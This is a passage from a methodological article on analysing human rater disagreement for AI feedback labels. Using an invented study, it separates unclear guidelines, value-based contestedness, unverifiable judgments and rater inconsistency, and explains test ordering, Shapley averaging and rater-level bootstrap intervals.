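"New minus within groups" is the extra disagreement that comes from mixing the two value groups. A large difference supports contestedness if both groups understood the new guideline. Pinheiro, Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Sen (1999), in *Multivariate CATANOVA and Applications to DNA Sequences in Categorical Data*, trace this subtraction to Gini, who in 1912 found a way to measure variation among categories, which have no average. His measure can be written as a count of the pairs that differ. In 1971, Light and Margolin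 divided such variation into a part within groups and a part between them. Pinheiro and colleagues use the same division to compare virus sequences from different places.

With two equal groups, the between-group part is half the difference between the across-group and within-group figures. We would expect the 0.20 for abortion if about 90% of one group and 10% of the other said yes on 25 of the 40 replies, and the groups agreed on the remaining 15.

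"Within groups minus repeat" reflects lasting differences between people in the same value group. They may differ in strictness, knowledge, how they read the rule, or values the team didn't measure. The last part, repeat disagreement, may come from slips, hesitation or guessing.

No part of the disagreement corresponds to unverifiability alone. Raters who guess about the statistics often contradict themselves when they judge the same item again, so most of their disagreement is counted under "repeat". If all the raters miss the same defect in a program, they agree with each other and no disagreement appears in any column. The analyst needs the experts and the reference answers to find either problem.

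### Why the order of subtraction matters

The four parts add up to the starting figure by construction, so their sum doesn't prove what caused the disagreement. Only the first subtraction compares conditions that the team assigned at random. Even in that comparison, the new guideline may have lowered disagreement by prescribing an answer.

The size of each part also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the team had measured the other figures for medical advice under the old guideline, and found disagreement of 0.24 within groups and 0.13 on repeats. The analyst could then start with the value groups and deal with the guideline later. Two ratings by the same person also come from the same group, so the group step must come before the repeat step, which leaves three possible orders.

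| Part | Guideline first | Guideline after groups | Guideline last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer guideline | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Value groups | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Other lasting differences | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Repeat | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In this example, the old rule didn't specify what "suitably cautious" meant, so the two groups interpreted it according to their own values. Some of the disagreement therefore depended on both the vague wording and the difference in values. Either step would remove this part, so its removal is attributed to whichever step comes first.

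The same problem arises in finance. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that replacing a forecast's inputs one at a time accounts for the whole change in the forecast, but the order can substantially change each input's share. According to *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023), theory gives no reason to prefer one order. The usual solution is to average over all the orders, which gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. Averaging the three columns above gives 0.07 for the guideline, 0.14 for the groups, 0.09 for other lasting differences and 0.10 for repeats.

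The average avoids an arbitrary choice, but it requires more ratings under a guideline that the team may be about to discard. Starting with the guideline is a reasonable convention because the team can change a rule more easily than it can change people's values, and a gap between groups is hard to interpret while the rule is unclear. An analyst who does this should report the order along with the parts.

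### Reaching a verdict on each rule

Someone who saw only the old-guideline column would treat the first four rules alike and think the code rule was the best of the five.

**The rule "Does not lecture the user" is vague.** The clearer guideline removed 0.24 of the 0.40 disagreement. The two value groups hardly differ, and experts disagree about as much as lay raters do. A manager who saw only the 0.40 might have decided that lecturing was a matter of taste and dropped the rule. The team should adopt the new wording after checking that raters also find the resulting labels acceptable.

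**Treats abortion fairly: contested.** The new wording and raters' expertise made almost no difference. Raters from different groups disagree more than three times as often as raters from the same group, and individuals seldom change their answers. The result of a majority vote would therefore depend on who was recruited. If 90% of one group and 10% of the other accept a reply, a panel with six members from the first group and four from the second would be expected to give 58% approval, and a panel with those numbers reversed would be expected to give 42%. A team that saw only the 0.40 might still take a majority vote or keep rewriting the rule. Whoever is responsible for the guideline should instead decide openly which standard of fairness applies, or allow more than one, and keep both groups' labels.

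OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a real project that distinguished unclear wording from disputed principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot replies, and a model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The researchers used the disagreements to propose changes to the document. They called a proposal a clarification if people's preferences fit the existing principles but the wording allowed another reading, and a change of principles if those preferences didn't fit. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred some and set others aside.

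In that project, the public disagreed with a document, whereas the abortion rule divides the raters themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that participants also disagreed with one another, and that on some matters no single default will satisfy everyone. The researchers inferred the changes from participants' rankings and explanations and didn't check the final proposals with them, so some of the "clarifications" may not have resolved their objections.

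**"The statistics are correct" is unverifiable for lay raters.** Disagreement is 0.38 both within and across groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues interpret poor agreement on both measures as a sign that raters have trouble agreeing regardless of group. Experts disagree only 10% of the time, and their majority is nearly always right. The lay majority gets 24 of 40 answers right, which is consistent with chance.

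The raters were probably paying attention, since they changed only 8 to 10% of their answers on lecturing, abortion and medical advice. The repeat figure of 0.30 could otherwise be mistaken for carelessness, and the 0.40 could be mistaken for a difference of opinion. The team should send these replies to people who can check them, or first test whether lay raters do well enough with the experts' sources. The study doesn't show whether they would, because its experts had both better sources and more training.

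**Suitably cautious medical advice** has a mixed diagnosis. The new guideline removed 0.12 of the disagreement, and another 0.10 comes from differences between the value groups. Experts disagree nearly as much as lay raters, and the psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* also failed to converge. A team that saw only the overall figure of 0.40 might choose one remedy and solve only part of the problem. It should keep the clearer wording, split the rule into narrower questions, and have someone decide those on which the value groups still differ. One question might be whether the reply says when to see a doctor, and another whether it should leave an adult to weigh the risk.

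In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) used narrower questions to find weak points in a set of categories. Experts had divided persuasive sentences in commercial documents into three types that were not supposed to overlap. Raters answered nine yes-or-no questions, three for each type. A few questions produced most of the unstable answers. Among sentences that fitted any type, nearly half fitted more than one according to at least some raters. A clearer definition might fix an unstable question, but if a sentence belongs to two types, the team has to redesign the categories or allow both labels. Rair and colleagues acknowledge that a split vote on a question may reflect either an unclear boundary or legitimate differences between raters.

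**"The code has no hidden defect" is unverifiable, although raters agree.** Disagreement among lay raters is 0.06 or less in every column, and experts disagree slightly more. But the lay majority is right about only 22 of the 40 programs, the score it would get by passing every program if 22 were sound and 18 had defects. If the team had looked only at the low disagreement, it would have accepted the labels and perhaps trained a model to write code that looks sound. It should discard the lay labels and use thorough tests or expert review instead.

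The few lay raters who reported a defect deserve attention, since one of them may be right. Rair and colleagues calculate stability only from items on which at least one rater marked the feature. Otherwise, agreement that a rare feature is absent can make a rule look clearer than it is.

Whatever the remedy, the team should collect new ratings afterwards. Harvey and colleagues point out that if a team had the correct answer for every item, it wouldn't need raters. Without those answers, it has to correct the rating process and have the items rated again.

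### The order of tests on a small budget

The full study needs 10,000 ratings, plus the repeats and 80 reference answers. A team with less money should start with the cheapest tests and with problems that agreement can hide:

1. Analyse the ratings that already exist. Look for replies with missing text, raters who used different versions of the guideline, and groups of disputed replies that raise the same question.
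2. Get reference answers for about ten randomly chosen replies under each factual rule, including replies on which everyone agreed.
3. Run the guideline experiment on the disputed rules that reference answers can't settle, and ask the raters about their values in a separate session.
4. Compare value groups among the raters who used the new guideline. This needs no further ratings.
5. Collect repeat ratings for rules on which people in the same group still disagree a lot.
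6. Bring in experts for the rules on which the reference answers revealed errors.

*Who and What?* (2026) supports the first step, arguing that research groups with little money can learn a good deal from existing collections. But none of the collections it examined recorded which batch each item belonged to, so some comparisons may be impossible.

The ratings are compared with reference answers early because no other test would reveal the problem with the code rule. If the majority vote of lay raters is wrong about 45% of programs, a random sample of ten programs has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of those errors.

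In the invented study, the team could run the guideline experiment on the lecturing, abortion and medical advice rules, using 20 replies for each. Ten raters using the old guideline and 20 using the new one would produce 1,800 ratings. Ten members of the original panel could rate ten replies about statistics a second time, and ten experts could judge 20 replies under each factual rule. The total would be 2,300 new ratings and 20 reference answers.

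This plan saves money by using fewer replies but keeps many raters on each one. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found the opposite approach best for predicting how a whole panel would label an item when only some of its labels are known. In three collections of emotion labels, the first extra label on an item improved the prediction 2.5 to just over 3 times as much as the second. Spreading a fixed budget across items did better than concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 comparisons. The paper warns that its results aren't a universal rule. To compare groups and guidelines, a team needs many people to judge the same reply.

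### Attaching uncertainty

A different set of raters or replies would have produced somewhat different figures. To estimate how different, the bootstrap repeatedly draws random samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the figures. The analyst must draw whole raters and whole replies rather than individual ratings, because one strict rater affects 40 ratings and one difficult reply affects 20.

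Drawing single ratings would hide this. Suppose 20 raters judge the same 40 replies, and the variance is 0.02 between raters, 0.05 between replies and 0.15 in the remainder. The variance of the overall share of yes answers is

0.02/20 + 0.05/40 + 0.15/800 = 0.0024

The standard error is the square root of this, or about 5 percentage points. A bootstrap that draws single ratings treats all 800 as independent and gives a variance of (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.15)/800, for a standard error of only 1.7 points.

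*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) recommends arranging the ratings in a grid, with a row for each rater and a column for each item, then resampling rows and columns separately. McCullagh had proved in 2000 that no bootstrap is exact for data of this kind. In the example, Owen's method gives a standard error of about 5.5 points, which slightly overstates the uncertainty. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the method to data with more than two crossed factors, and reports that it usually still overstates the uncertainty only slightly when many combinations are missing.

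For each rule in the invented study, the calculation has five steps:

1. Draw 40 replies at random with replacement, and use the same draw for both guidelines and the experts.
2. Draw raters with replacement, separately for each guideline and value group, so that the groups stay equal in size. Do the same for the experts.
3. Take every rating that belongs to a drawn rater and a drawn reply, including any repeat rating.
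4. Recalculate the disagreement figures, the four parts and the accuracy of the majority.
5. Do this about 2,000 times. The range containing the middle 95% of the results for each figure is its interval.

Some raters and replies will be drawn more than once. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains that if a participant is drawn twice and an item three times, the participant's rating of that item appears six times in the new sample.

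These copies distort pairwise disagreement within groups, because a rater always agrees with their own copy. With ten raters per group, about 10% of the pairs within a group would match a person with their own copy. On the statistics rule, within-group disagreement would then fall from 0.38 to about 0.34 while across-group disagreement stayed at 0.38, which would look like a small clash of values. The analyst should therefore count only pairs of different people.

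Keeping each rater's answers together can change a conclusion. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used the ratings in DICES to simulate comparisons between two AI models, one deliberately made slightly worse. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each item, and 0.045 when they drew the same raters for all the items. In a collection of toxicity ratings where each batch of 20 comments had its own raters, allowing for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. These analyses require a code identifying each rater, which many public collections omit.

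Suppose the bootstrap gives the medical-advice rule an interval of 0.02 to 0.22 for the guideline's part and 0.03 to 0.18 for the value groups' part. Both intervals exclude zero, so the mixed verdict stands, but the team can't tell which part is larger. If the second interval had included zero, the team could still adopt the clearer wording, but it should recruit more raters from each group before concluding that the rule is contested.
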